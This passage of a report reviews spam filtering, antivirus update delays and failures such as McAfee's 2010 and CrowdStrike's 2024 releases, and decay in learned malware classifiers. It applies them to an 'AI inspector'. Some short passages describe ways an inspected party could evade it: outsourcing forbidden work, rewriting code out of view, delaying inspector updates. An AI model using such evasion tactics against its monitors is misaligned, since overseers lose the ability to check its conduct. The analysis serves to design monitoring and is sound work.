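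Spammers responded by sending from other people's computers. Guerra and colleagues summarise earlier research describing how spammers moved from sending directly to using badly configured servers, and later to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under central control. A botnet supplies thousands of addresses, so blocking one has little effect. In Irwin and Friedman's study, 68,104 messages had already passed a server that used blocklists.

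Blocklists can also penalise people who have not sent spam. If a spammer forges the return address, a server that cannot deliver the message may send an error notice to that address's owner. Bhowmick and Hazarika note that servers sending many such notices can end up on blocklists.

The most dramatic action against senders was disconnecting a hosting company, which involved no filtering. The company was McColo, in California, and its customers included the operators of several large botnets. Brian Krebs, then at The Washington Post, presented evidence about McColo to the companies that connected it to the internet, and they cut it off on 11 November 2008. Spam worldwide fell almost at once, by roughly two-thirds on most estimates. Defeating image spam had not produced a comparable fall.

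Spam returned to its earlier level after about four months, by the second half of March 2009, according to Google's filtering service, Postini. The hijacked computers were still infected and needed only someone to send them commands. Srizbi, one of the largest botnets, had been programmed to look for new control servers at domain names it calculated. The security company FireEye worked out the names and registered them before the operators could, but stopped after about two weeks because of the cost, and the operators regained control.

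Spammers took four months to recover from the McColo shutdown, longer than PDF spam lasted, and they had to rebuild part of their business to do it. But defenders could repeat the action only against a target that many botnets shared, and the shutdown gave botnet operators good reason to spread out their control servers.

### Proving who sent a message

Email originally let anyone put any name in the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder:

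- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send mail for it.
- DKIM adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that SPF or DKIM has verified, and lets the owner say what should happen to messages that fail.

For years many senders did not adopt the email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that large senders would have to use all three from February 2024. Google applied the rule to anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Those senders also had to offer an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing mail and keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below 0.3%.

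Google later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and that senders had sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. Google at first returned temporary errors for messages that broke its rules, then began rejecting some of them in April 2024. It announced stricter enforcement from November 2025. Outlook.com introduced similar requirements for large senders in May 2025.

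The figures measure unauthenticated mail, not spam, so the count falls when a company sets up DKIM for its newsletter and also when a spammer sets it up for a fraudulent domain. The senders in Barracuda's report set it up on domains that imitated well-known ones. Authentication establishes which domain is responsible for a message, but a filter still has to assess whether that domain is trustworthy.

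### What a new identity costs

Spammers can change the wording of their messages at almost no cost, because software can apply a disguise that works to the next million messages. Each new sender identity costs them something, and it is useful only until filters block it.

Having to register a new domain name does little by itself to stop spammers. A slide by Samosseiko and Thomas (2006), of the antivirus company Sophos, describes a domain that was registered at 1:28 a.m. and appeared in spam at 1:30. If a domain costs about $10, the 148 domains in Microsoft's campaign would have cost $1,480, or about a tenth of a cent for each of the 1.3 million messages sent on the first day, and less if the domains worked for longer. If filters had blocked each domain after 1,000 messages, each message would have cost a cent. Blocking senders faster therefore raises spammers' cost per message.

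A good reputation is harder to replace because it takes time to build. A filter can treat a two-minute-old domain with suspicion, however the spammer words the message. Authentication helps because it stops spammers from forging the name of a bank or shop with a long good record, so they have to earn a reputation of their own or find someone else's to use.

The operators in the campaign Microsoft described sent their messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with established network addresses and working authentication. In two measured weeks, about 92% of the volume came from a single block of 256 addresses. Microsoft warned against blocking those addresses on that evidence alone, because legitimate newsletters came from them too. ActiveCampaign said its own checks produced the same result with or without the invisible characters, and that it treated heavy use of those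 characters as suspicious.

### Hijacked accounts

Spammers can avoid most of the work of establishing a new identity by taking over an existing one. eWeek's *Spammers Tapping into Legit Reputations* describes Commtouch's finding that spammers were tricking people, many of them university students, into giving up their passwords and then sending spam from the universities' domains. The spammers also opened thousands of free email accounts by defeating the tests meant to block automated sign-ups.

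Authentication cannot stop this, because a message from a hijacked account does come from the domain it names. Attackers still use this method. SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally* says that Barracuda's 2026 threat report describes attackers sending convincing messages from compromised inboxes. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* summarises a case from August 2026 in which traditional security systems missed malicious emails because they all came from legitimate, authenticated accounts.

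An inspected party cannot replace its own identity, but it could achieve something similar by giving the forbidden work to a contractor or subsidiary that the agreement doesn't cover. The inspector would then find only permitted activity under the party's own name.

When a sender's identity is genuine, defenders have to look for changes in behaviour. ThaiCERT's summary recommends monitoring accounts for unusual activity and changed permissions, giving each account only the access it needs, and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The login requirement makes accounts harder to steal, so it helps before any spam has been sent.

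## Antivirus updates: short-lived signatures, late detections and faulty releases

Malware distributors learned to alter their files as easily as spammers reworded their messages. Metamorphic viruses had carried the code for altering themselves in every copy. By 2007 some distributors kept such code on their own web servers instead, so victims downloaded only the altered malware.

### A new file for almost every victim

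Security companies call this server-side polymorphism. Graham Cluley's *Server-side polymorphism* compares it with the polymorphic viruses of the early 1990s, such as Tequila and those built with Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine. The best-known early case was Storm, malware that added its victims' PCs to a botnet. It spread by email from January 2007, at first as an attached program and later that year through links to websites that infected visitors. *Playing with Storm* (2008) describes a video in which a researcher visits a Storm website with different browsers. The site changes the padding in its file at each download and sends different attack code to Internet Explorer and Firefox.

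Virus Bulletin (2007) reported that other servers produced a modified program about every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. If an antivirus company needed four hours to collect a file, test a signature and deliver it, the server would have replaced the file 16 times. In Computerwoche's *RSA*, a security vendor said that Storm's operators sent out more than 40,000 variants in short bursts, and that a variant had often stopped circulating by the time its signature arrived. The vendor had a product to sell, but its claim fits what others saw.

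Every virus that used the Mutation Engine contained a copy of it, so the developer of the VirHunt module could work out everything the engine might generate. An analyst studying Storm had only the server's output. By comparing thousands of downloaded files, the analyst might learn what they had in common, but not what the generator would do next, and the distributor could replace it overnight without notice. A server can also respond differently to different visitors. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that some phishing pages now redirect visitors who seem to be using analysis tools, or show them an error.

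Keeping the generator on a server had drawbacks too. A 1992 virus could spread from disk to disk without its author's help, but anyone who downloaded Storm had to reach a working website, which defenders could block or get shut down. The altered files also had to carry out their malicious actions when they ran, so generic decryption and behaviour monitoring could still catch them.

An inspected party could likewise rewrite its code on a machine outside the inspection and show the inspector only the result. A list of known forbidden code would then be of little use, so the inspector would have to recognise what the code does.

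### What the 58-second figure measures

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security breaches with data from dozens of organisations. Its *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2015) found that 70% to 90% of malware samples, depending on the source, were unique to one organisation. The next year's edition found that 99% of malware fingerprints were "only seen for 58 seconds or less", as quoted in Palo Alto Networks' *2016 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* (2016).

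These numbers measure how long a file lasts, and a detection method can last much longer, so they don't show that antivirus software no longer works, though many people have cited them as evidence that it doesn't. Verizon counted a sample as unique if no other known malware matched it byte for byte, so changing one byte of padding was enough to make a sample unique. Security products had also caught all the samples, whether by signatures, by rules of thumb or by running the file in isolation. A fingerprint taken from another victim's file could not have caught a file that no other victim received, so something less exact must have caught most of them.

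The 58-second figure also does not measure how long attackers take to adapt. SafeBreach, another security company, says in its summary of the 2016 edition that most malware was seen only once. A file seen once has no measurable lifetime, and it counts towards the 99% whether its maker abandoned it because an engine had detected it or never meant to use it twice.

Many of the different files belonged to the same malware families. Verizon found that 20 families made up about 70% of malware activity in 2014, compared with seven in 2005. The variety of families had grown, but much more slowly than the number of different files.

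Counting files also gives a file sent once as much weight as a file sent a million times. Palo Alto Networks contributed data on more than 38 million network sessions that carried 2.7 million different malware samples, an average of 14 sessions per sample. If 99% of those samples appeared in a single session each, the remaining 27,000 would account for about 35 million sessions, or 93% of the total. A list of those 27,000 fingerprints would miss nearly every file but still stop most deliveries, if defenders could compile it in time. The real distribution is probably less extreme, since a burst of email can deliver one file many times in 58 seconds, but the share of unique files is clearly a poor measure of the share of attacks that fingerprints can stop.

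Fingerprints seem to be a poor way for one organisation to warn another. According to figures SecurityBrief UK quotes from the 2016 edition, about 20,000 of almost 3.8 million fingerprints, or about 0.5%, appeared at more than one organisation. That is lower than the 10% to 30% implied by the 2015 figure. The contributors and their data changed between editions, so the difference may not be a trend.

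More recent data on phishing show that attackers still reuse infrastructure even when they change web addresses. Help Net Security reports figures from Cofense, which sells phishing defenses, on the web addresses that started infections in 2025. Of these, 76% appeared only once across Cofense's customers, but 94% of those one-time addresses were on infrastructure that Cofense had seen before. Only about 5% of all the addresses both appeared once and were on unfamiliar infrastructure.

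A blocklist of full addresses would therefore be nearly useless against the 76, while one that covered the infrastructure might stop 71 of them. But previously observed infrastructure isn't always safe to block, because attackers also deliver their tools through trusted cloud hosting services. Blocking one of these services would also block its legitimate customers, as with the marketing service in Microsoft's invisible-character campaign. The figures fit the spam record, in which senders changed their wording much more readily than the machines they used.

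### How late engines recognise a new file

Antivirus companies often label a file harmless at first and malicious later. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) found this shift in the verdicts on VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with dozens of companies' antivirus engines. It concluded that the companies would rather miss malware than raise a false alarm. One way to avoid false alarms is to wait for more evidence, which delays detection.

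Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed record of such changes in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They picked 14,423 Windows program files first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half of the files were flagged by at least one engine that day, and the rest by none. They then had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days, losing 18 days to technical faults, and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

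The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. Roughly two-thirds of the changes came in pairs, with an engine switching its verdict and then switching back at the next scan. In 15% of the changes, the engine's version and update date were the same as at the previous scan. Most of the rest came with an update.

The measured delay in detection depends on how many engines must flag a file. The table counts a file as malicious on a given day if at least the stated number of engines flagged it.

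| Engines required | Clean throughout | Verdict changed | Malicious throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,352 | 6,004 | 7,067 |
| 2 | 6,975 | 442 | 7,006 |
| 40 | 7,690 | 4,357 | 2,376 |

When one engine's detection was enough to label a file malicious, the label changed at some point for 42% of the files, though many of those changes were temporary false alarms. When two detections were required, only 3% changed. Nearly all the files that ever reached two detections had done so on the first day. A threshold of 40 engines was much less reliable. During the year, 6,733 files reached 40 detections at some point, but only 2,376 had that many every day.

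A few engines tend to recognise a new malicious file quickly, while customers of other companies may have to wait. The study cannot show how often all the engines miss the same new piece of malware, because a harmful file that all 65 missed for a year would look the same as a harmless one.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also made files whose nature they knew. They used each of two commercial tools to disguise the same four known ransomware programs (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment), producing 60 new files per tool, and checked that every file still caused damage. More than three months later, about 75% of engines detected nearly all the files from one tool, but only about 25% detected nearly all those from the other. The choice of tool therefore made a large difference to detection.

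Some of the successful engines were probably detecting the disguise itself. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same tools to two harmless programs, about three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the 80 resulting files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Software companies use such tools to protect their products from copying, so these were false positives. The engines flagged almost none of 156 ordinary, undisguised programs.

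The 65 engines also provide far fewer than 65 independent verdicts. Six of them, including BitDefender and ESET-NOD32, gave nearly identical series of verdicts on 98% of the files. Microsoft's engine closely matched two from McAfee and one from Cyren. Some matches are easy to explain. ZoneAlarm, for example, uses Kaspersky's engine.

Zhu and colleagues looked for influence between engines by counting how often one changed its verdict within a week of another making the same change. Four engines, AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit, tended to follow many of the others, and no single engine led them all. Timing alone cannot prove copying, since two companies may receive the same sample from a third. Whether engines copy each other or share a source, an evader who gets past one may get past several, and a mistaken verdict can spread from one engine to others. Inspectors from different suppliers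 would have the same weakness if they shared a model or training examples.

A later study, *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024), measured the delay more directly by collecting VirusTotal's verdicts over 90 days on 1,500 samples that security researchers had shared as malware in November 2023. On the first day, an average of about 64% of engines flagged each sample. The average rose to almost 69% within 30 days and then stayed level.

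Of every 100 engines, 36 did not flag a typical sample on the first day. Only about five of those 36 flagged it a month later, and detection had not improved further after three months. Some engines cannot scan every type of file, so some may never flag the sample. Haq and colleagues also found large differences between engines. In a much larger collection, nine of 87 engines detected an average of more than 95% of samples from the 20 most common families, while the median engine detected 72%. Combining engines improved detection, but using more than about seven added little.

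Haq's samples had already been identified as malware, so the attack probably began before the study did. In *Maat*, Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) describe an extreme case, an Android app that no engine had flagged in 2013. When they had it rescanned in 2018, 17 engines flagged it as malicious, and six months later the number had fallen to about ten. VirusTotal rescans files only on request, so the first detection could have come at any time between the 2013 and 2018 scans. Researchers who had used the app as an example of harmless software had mislabelled it, and such errors are a problem for classifiers trained on those labels.

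### From monthly disks to cloud lookups

Antivirus companies have sped up the delivery of updates far more than the recognition of new malware. In the early 1990s they mailed customers floppy disks every month or quarter, and some put newer files on bulletin boards in between. The internet made weekly downloads practical. McAfee switched from weekly to daily signature files in February 2005, by which time email worms could reach much of the world in hours.

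Daily updates are now at the slow end for antivirus software. ClamAV still calls its main stream of new signatures the "daily" database, but its update program checks for a new version 12 times a day by default. Microsoft releases signatures for Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, several times a day. Frequent releases limit only one part of the response time, because a company that publishes every two hours can still take a month to notice that its product is missing a threat.

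Cloud lookups remove most of the remaining delivery time. When the antivirus program finds an unfamiliar file, it sends a fingerprint or other details to the company's servers, which check whether the file is malicious. By default, Defender can hold a suspicious file for up to 10 seconds while it waits for the result, and an administrator can extend this to a minute. As soon as the company identifies a file as malicious, lookups protect every connected customer from it.

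In principle, a lookup could also make files produced by server-side polymorphism easier to detect, because the company can see how many of its customers have a given file and when it first appeared. A ten-minute-old program that exists on only one computer deserves some suspicion, and a distributor who makes a new file for every victim produces only programs like this. Random words became a sign of spam in a similar way. But a tool that a small company wrote for its own staff is just as rare, so rarity can only be one piece of evidence among several.

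Zhu and colleagues tested how much an internet connection matters by installing desktop products from 36 companies and scanning files they had made themselves, both online and offline. The results were the same for 23 products. Of the other 13, nine detected more malware when connected, but in seven of them a larger share of the alarms were false. The companies' online engines at VirusTotal generally detected more than their desktop products and were more prone to false positives.

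A faulty antivirus update can reach computers within minutes, as fast as a good one. Antivirus programs can delete files and stop other programs, and parts of them usually run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, McAfee released signature file 5958, which contained a new detection for a virus called Wecorl. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the detection also matched svchost.exe, a program that Windows needs for networking and many other basic functions. McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the file, and the computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly.

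McAfee withdrew the update within hours and issued a corrected one, number 5959. That protected computers that had not yet installed the faulty file, but many that had installed it could no longer download anything, so somebody had to go to each of those machines and restore svchost.exe by hand.

McAfee never published how many machines were affected. It estimated that the fault had affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts, but an account could be a company with tens of thousands of computers. At the University of Michigan's medical school, about 8,000 of 25,000 computers crashed. Some hospitals in Rhode Island treated only serious emergencies, and an Australian supermarket chain closed stores because its tills stopped working.

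McAfee first said that the update had passed its quality tests, but later admitted to customers that staff had skipped some of the normal steps, including peer review of the new detection. The risk assessment had also been inadequate, and a proper one would have triggered more tests. No test machine combined Windows XP Service Pack 3 with the current version of McAfee's business product, even though XP was still the most widely used version of Windows in offices.

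A single scan of a standard XP machine would have revealed the error. McAfee promised to add the missing combinations to its tests, enforce its review rules and assess risk more strictly. It also planned to use its cloud service to check detections against a list of critical system files, so that a bad signature alone could not remove one. This last measure is the most useful because it would work even if someone skipped the others.

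### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that watches for suspicious behaviour on company computers. It updates Falcon with new versions of the program and with files of detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content. In 2024, CrowdStrike tested new versions extensively, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent the rule files to all customers at once so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

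In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon that could check for the misuse of named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The rules for these checks could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never read it. CrowdStrike tested this type of rule in March and released four of them in March and April without trouble.

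CrowdStrike released two more on 19 July. One of them required a particular value for the 21st item. The list had no 21st item, so Falcon read past the end of it in memory and crashed. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike's automatic checker for new rules also assumed that there would be 21 items, so it passed the faulty rule. Nobody then loaded the two rules into a working copy of Falcon on a Windows machine. CrowdStrike explained that it had relied on the March tests, the checker and the earlier successful releases, but none of those releases had used the part that was broken.

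CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, less than 1% of those in use. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike's response time of 78 minutes was very good, but it made little difference to anyone whose computer had already crashed. Most of these machines crashed again at every restart, before they could download the replacement. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often after finding the key to an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty release.

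If CrowdStrike had staged the release, sending the file to 1% of those machines and waiting an hour before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have gone without two extra rules for that hour, and most of them would probably not have needed either one.

CrowdStrike then corrected the number of items, made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it, and repaired the checker. It began testing each new rule file more thoroughly and releasing it in stages, first to its own machines and then to small groups of customers. It also let customers decide when to receive these files and hired outside companies to review its code and testing.

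Microsoft also changed its rules, and now requires the antivirus companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually while watching for failures. In 2025 it began giving some of them early access to a version of Windows in which security products can run outside the kernel, where a crash would stop the product but leave the computer running.

McAfee's engine wrongly flagged a harmless file as malware, while Falcon crashed before it could give a verdict. But both companies treated a routine content update as less risky than a new version of the program, and both skipped a test on an ordinary computer that would have taken minutes. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive in 2024, had reason to know the danger, because he had been McAfee's chief technology officer in 2010.

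The operators of an AI inspector could avoid much of this danger by giving it no power to delete or stop anything. A bad update might still produce false accusations at every site on the same day, but people could review them before acting, whereas McAfee's software removed svchost.exe before anyone could object. Staged releases would be harder to use. CrowdStrike's customers gain some safety by delaying an update and have no wish to help attackers, but an inspected party that could delay updates would get extra time with a version of the inspector it already knew how to evade.

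## Learned malware classifiers: measured decay and retraining

Antivirus companies update their products so often that few customers run an old version for long. This makes it hard to see how fast a detector would fail without updates. Researchers instead use archived malware to measure this. They train a classifier on samples from one year, leave it unchanged, and test it on samples from later years. Most of the long-term measurements use Android apps, because a public archive called AndroZoo holds millions of them, along with their dates and the verdicts of VirusTotal's antivirus engines.

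For a long time, published tests showed little sign of decay, and some classifiers scored as high as 0.99 out of 1. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) traced such scores to two flaws. The tests mixed old and new apps, and many contained far too much malware. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, twice as many as the first study.

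### How a test can hide decay

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling all the apps and dividing them into ten parts. They train it on nine parts, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. If the apps date from 2014 to 2016, the classifier may be trained on malware from November 2016 and tested on malware from March 2014. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training data, but a classifier in real use has to detect malware from families that did not exist when its training ended.

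Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for an honest test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the harmless and the malicious apps must come from the same dates. If all the malware is older than some new Android function, a classifier can do well by treating any app that uses the function as harmless.
3. The share of malware in the test must be realistic. Estimates for Android ran from 6% to 18.8%, and both versions of the study used about 10%.

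The third rule matters because of the way researchers usually score classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the classifier flags, which is its detection rate. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A useless classifier that flags every app has a recall of 1. If 90% of the test apps are malware, its precision is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.95. If 10% are malware, its F1 is 0.18.

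MaMaDroid, a classifier that models how an app's functions call one another, had a published score of 0.99 on a collection that was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even on apps from later years. Drebin, which adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests, scored 0.94. Someone who followed the first two rules but not the third would have concluded that both classifiers stayed accurate over time, although flagging every app as malware would have scored about as well.

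With 10% malware, the results looked very different. DeepDrebin, in the last row, feeds Drebin's features into a neural network.

| Classifier and apps | F1 with shuffled apps | F1 when trained on 2014 and tested on later years |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin, 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin, 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The last figure may be too low, because the same classifier averaged 0.49 when Kan and colleagues scored each month separately. Even so, all four scores fell by more than a third.

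### Area under time

A single score for several years does not show when a classifier failed. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculated F1 for each month and summarised the monthly scores as the area under time, or AUT. If f₁, f₂ and so on up to f_N are the scores for N months, then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_N−1 + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Suppose a classifier scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and their mean gives an AUT of 0.6. A classifier that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT, although the first classifier starts out better and ends with half the second's score. AUT is therefore good for comparing classifiers over a fixed period, but not for deciding when to replace one.

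The ranking of classifiers by AUT can also change with the length of the test period. Over two years, the first study gave the neural network an AUT of 0.64, against 0.58 for Drebin, which suggested that deep learning aged better. Over four years, Kan and colleagues found 0.49 for the neural network and 0.50 for Drebin, and they withdrew the claim that deep learning had a general advantage.

Their results for shorter periods are more informative:

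| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Drebin's F1 score was 0.75 in the first quarter of 2015 and first fell below half of that in the first quarter of 2017, so its half-life was about two years when measured by F1 instead of detection rate. The decline was uneven. The score barely fell between the first and third quarters of 2015, then fell by 0.12 in a single quarter. It recovered to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and dropped to 0.14 in the fourth.

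Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. Kan and colleagues tried to reduce the misses without collecting new data, by removing harmless apps from the training set until 55% of it was malware. Drebin then missed 2,842 fewer malicious apps but flagged 8,852 more harmless ones, and its AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. DeepDrebin did better with a smaller adjustment, which prevented about 1,670 misses and added the same number of false alarms.

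Windows programs and PDF files seemed to change more slowly. A classifier trained on three months of Windows programs from the EMBER collection had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. One trained on four weeks of PDF files scored 0.97 over ten weeks, but ten weeks may be too short for much to change. The Windows test was also fairly easy, since EMBER counts a program as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it.

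### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled a much longer record from AndroZoo, with 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025 but none from 2015. Of these apps, 369,906 are malware. They trained four classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back each December's apps for a first test. They then tested the same classifiers on apps from 2016 and 2017, and then on apps from 2018 to 2025.

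They ran a similar experiment on APIGraph, an older collection. They trained classifiers on apps from 2012 and tested them on apps from 2013, then 2014, then 2015 to 2018. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a classifier built from many decision trees.

| Test period | F1 on LAMDA | Malware missed on LAMDA | F1 on APIGraph | Malware missed on APIGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 2% | 0.86 | 22% |
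| Near | 0.59 | 51% | 0.67 | 48% |
| Far | 0.47 | 64% | 0.68 | 45% |

The first score on LAMDA is slightly inflated because the training data included apps from 2014, while the classifier was tested on apps from December 2013. On APIGraph, the first test came a year after training and the near test a year after that, whereas LAMDA's near test covered the second and third years after training. Haque and colleagues conclude that LAMDA contains stronger drift, and its far results support them, but the different gaps between training and testing probably explain some of the contrast.

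LightGBM detected 49% of malware on average in 2016 and 2017, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across the two years and five repeated runs. If the runs agreed closely within each year, its detection rate must have fallen suddenly, from roughly 80% in 2016 to roughly 20% in 2017. The rate would then have halved about two years after the training data ended.

That matches the half-life in Kan and colleagues' experiment, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because both studies took their apps from AndroZoo, trained on data ending in 2014 and found a low point in 2017. A change in what AndroZoo collected could have affected both. It collected fewer apps at the end of 2016, and Haque and colleagues found only 21,359 malicious apps for 2017, less than half as many as for 2016.

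Wrong labels may also have contributed to the fall. When Haque and colleagues checked the current verdicts on VirusTotal, 5.2% of the apps they had counted as malware for 2017 now appeared harmless, compared with 0.4% for 2016. For 48% of the 2017 malware, fewer engines flagged the app than before. A classifier that correctly passed a harmless app labeled as malware would have been scored as missing malware. But wrong labels on about 5% of the malware cannot account for most of a fall from about 80% to 20%.

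The classifiers did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018. A classifier's performance therefore depends on more than its age. Ten malware families appeared in every year that LAMDA covers up to 2024, so part of what a classifier learned in 2014 could still be useful a decade later.

The scores for the last two years need more caution. LAMDA has more than 44,000 harmless apps for each of those years, but only 794 malicious ones for 2024 and 23 for 2025. At LightGBM's average false-positive rate of 1.3% for the far period, the harmless apps of 2025 would produce about 580 false alarms, so even a classifier that caught all 23 malicious apps would have an F1 of only 0.07. The far average gives 2025 the same weight as 2022, which has 41,648 malicious apps. LAMDA also departs from the third rule in the other direction, because its designers aimed for equal numbers of harmless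 and malicious apps and came close in most years.

### How much of the decay was evasion

Haque and colleagues attribute drift to evasion and to changes in Android and developers' habits. One of their examples of evasion is SoumniBot, malware that obscures the file where an Android app declares its permissions and components. Drebin takes some of its features from that file. None of these studies measures how much of the decay each cause produced.

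The false-positive rate is only weak evidence of whether malware authors were evading the classifier. On LAMDA, LightGBM's rate fell from 2.7% in the first test to 1.3% in the far one, which Haque and colleagues attribute to the steadier behaviour of harmless apps. The rate could also have fallen because the classifier recognised fewer of the apps over time and passed most of them. A classifier that flags apps with familiar signs of malware will miss new malware without those signs, whether its author was trying to hide them or simply wrote a different program.

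Of the ten malware families that lasted, most kept fairly stable features, while three fluctuated, most sharply around 2017 and 2018. If developers had generally been rewriting their malware to avoid detection, we would expect less stability. A change in which families were circulating therefore probably explains part of the fall in 2017.

The slower decay on Windows also suggests that ordinary change is a cause. People who write Windows malware have at least as much reason to avoid detection as those who write Android malware, but Windows itself changes more slowly. Kan and colleagues think this slower change is why they found less drift on Windows. Differences in how they selected and labelled the malware could also explain some of the gap.

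A stronger reason to doubt that evasion caused most of the measured decay is that nobody was protecting phones with a copy of Drebin frozen in 2014, so malware authors had little to gain by studying it. They were trying to get past commercial antivirus products and app stores. Their disguises may have fooled Drebin as a side effect, but few would have been designed to.

The labels are also wrong for the most successful evasions. LAMDA and both versions of *TESSERACT* count an app as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they leave out apps flagged by one to three engines. Malware that evaded every engine therefore counts as harmless, and the test records a false positive when a classifier correctly flags it.

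A half-life of about two years thus better describes a detector that nobody is studying than one under attack. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers needed hours or days of queries to beat a particular filter. An AI inspector would face both gradual decay and deliberate attacks, and the decay would happen even if every inspected party behaved honestly.

### Retraining on a few chosen apps

The most thorough remedy for drift is to label every new app each month and retrain on all of them. Kan and colleagues compared this with active learning, which requires less labeling because people label only the apps the classifier is least certain about. The last two columns show the AUT over four years. The number of working days is based on reviewers labeling 80 apps a day.

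| Apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Working days | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 25 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 126 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 252 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 629 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| All | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.794 | 0.819 |

Labelling 1% of the apps achieved nearly half the improvement that came from labelling all of them. Further gains took many more labels. Going from 25% to 100% quadrupled the number of labelled apps but added about 0.03 to each score.

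Retraining with every app labeled did not restore the score measured when apps were shuffled regardless of date, and it could not make up for unsuitable features. In the first study, Pendlebury and colleagues retrained MaMaDroid each month on all the labeled apps, and it reached an AUT of 0.68 over two years. Drebin reached 0.71 with labels for 1% of the apps.

Another approach is to set aside apps that seem too different from the training data for the classifier to judge reliably. When Kan and colleagues tried this with Drebin, its AUT rose only to 0.54, and 29,391 apps were left for people to check. Labelling 20,127 apps and retraining on them took less work and raised the AUT to 0.71.

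In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compare eight ways of choosing what to label, on both Android and Windows. Their Windows data was 1.5 million programs from EMBER. They trained a classifier on the first month and then updated it monthly. In each test, they adjusted the threshold to flag 1% of harmless programs, so a higher F1 could not come from accepting more false alarms.

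| Programs labelled each month | F1 with the best method of choosing | F1 with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| 1% | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| 2% | 0.819 | 0.814 |
| 5% | 0.865 | 0.831 |
| 10% | 0.904 | 0.865 |
| All | 0.914 | 0.914 |

With 10% of the labels, the classifier scored within 0.01 of full retraining, which is the basis for the claim that defenders can avoid 90% of the labelling. The result for Android was similar, and one of the two Android classifiers scored slightly higher with 10% of the labels (0.863) than with all of them (0.854).

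The selection method mattered less than one might expect when very few samples were chosen for retraining. On the Windows programs, choosing 1% at random was almost as good as the best method, and one elaborate method, with an F1 of 0.648, did worse than no retraining. A small batch can easily be unrepresentative, and retraining then fits the classifier to the batch's oddities.

The frozen classifier's F1 of 0.663 also gives reason to doubt that Windows malware drifts slowly. Minnei and colleagues started with one month of training data instead of the three that Kan and colleagues used, which may explain part of the lower score. EMBER also combines two yearly releases with different ways of selecting programs, and its makers deliberately put harder malware into the second, so some of the fall reflects how they built the collection.

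### Labels from the classifier itself

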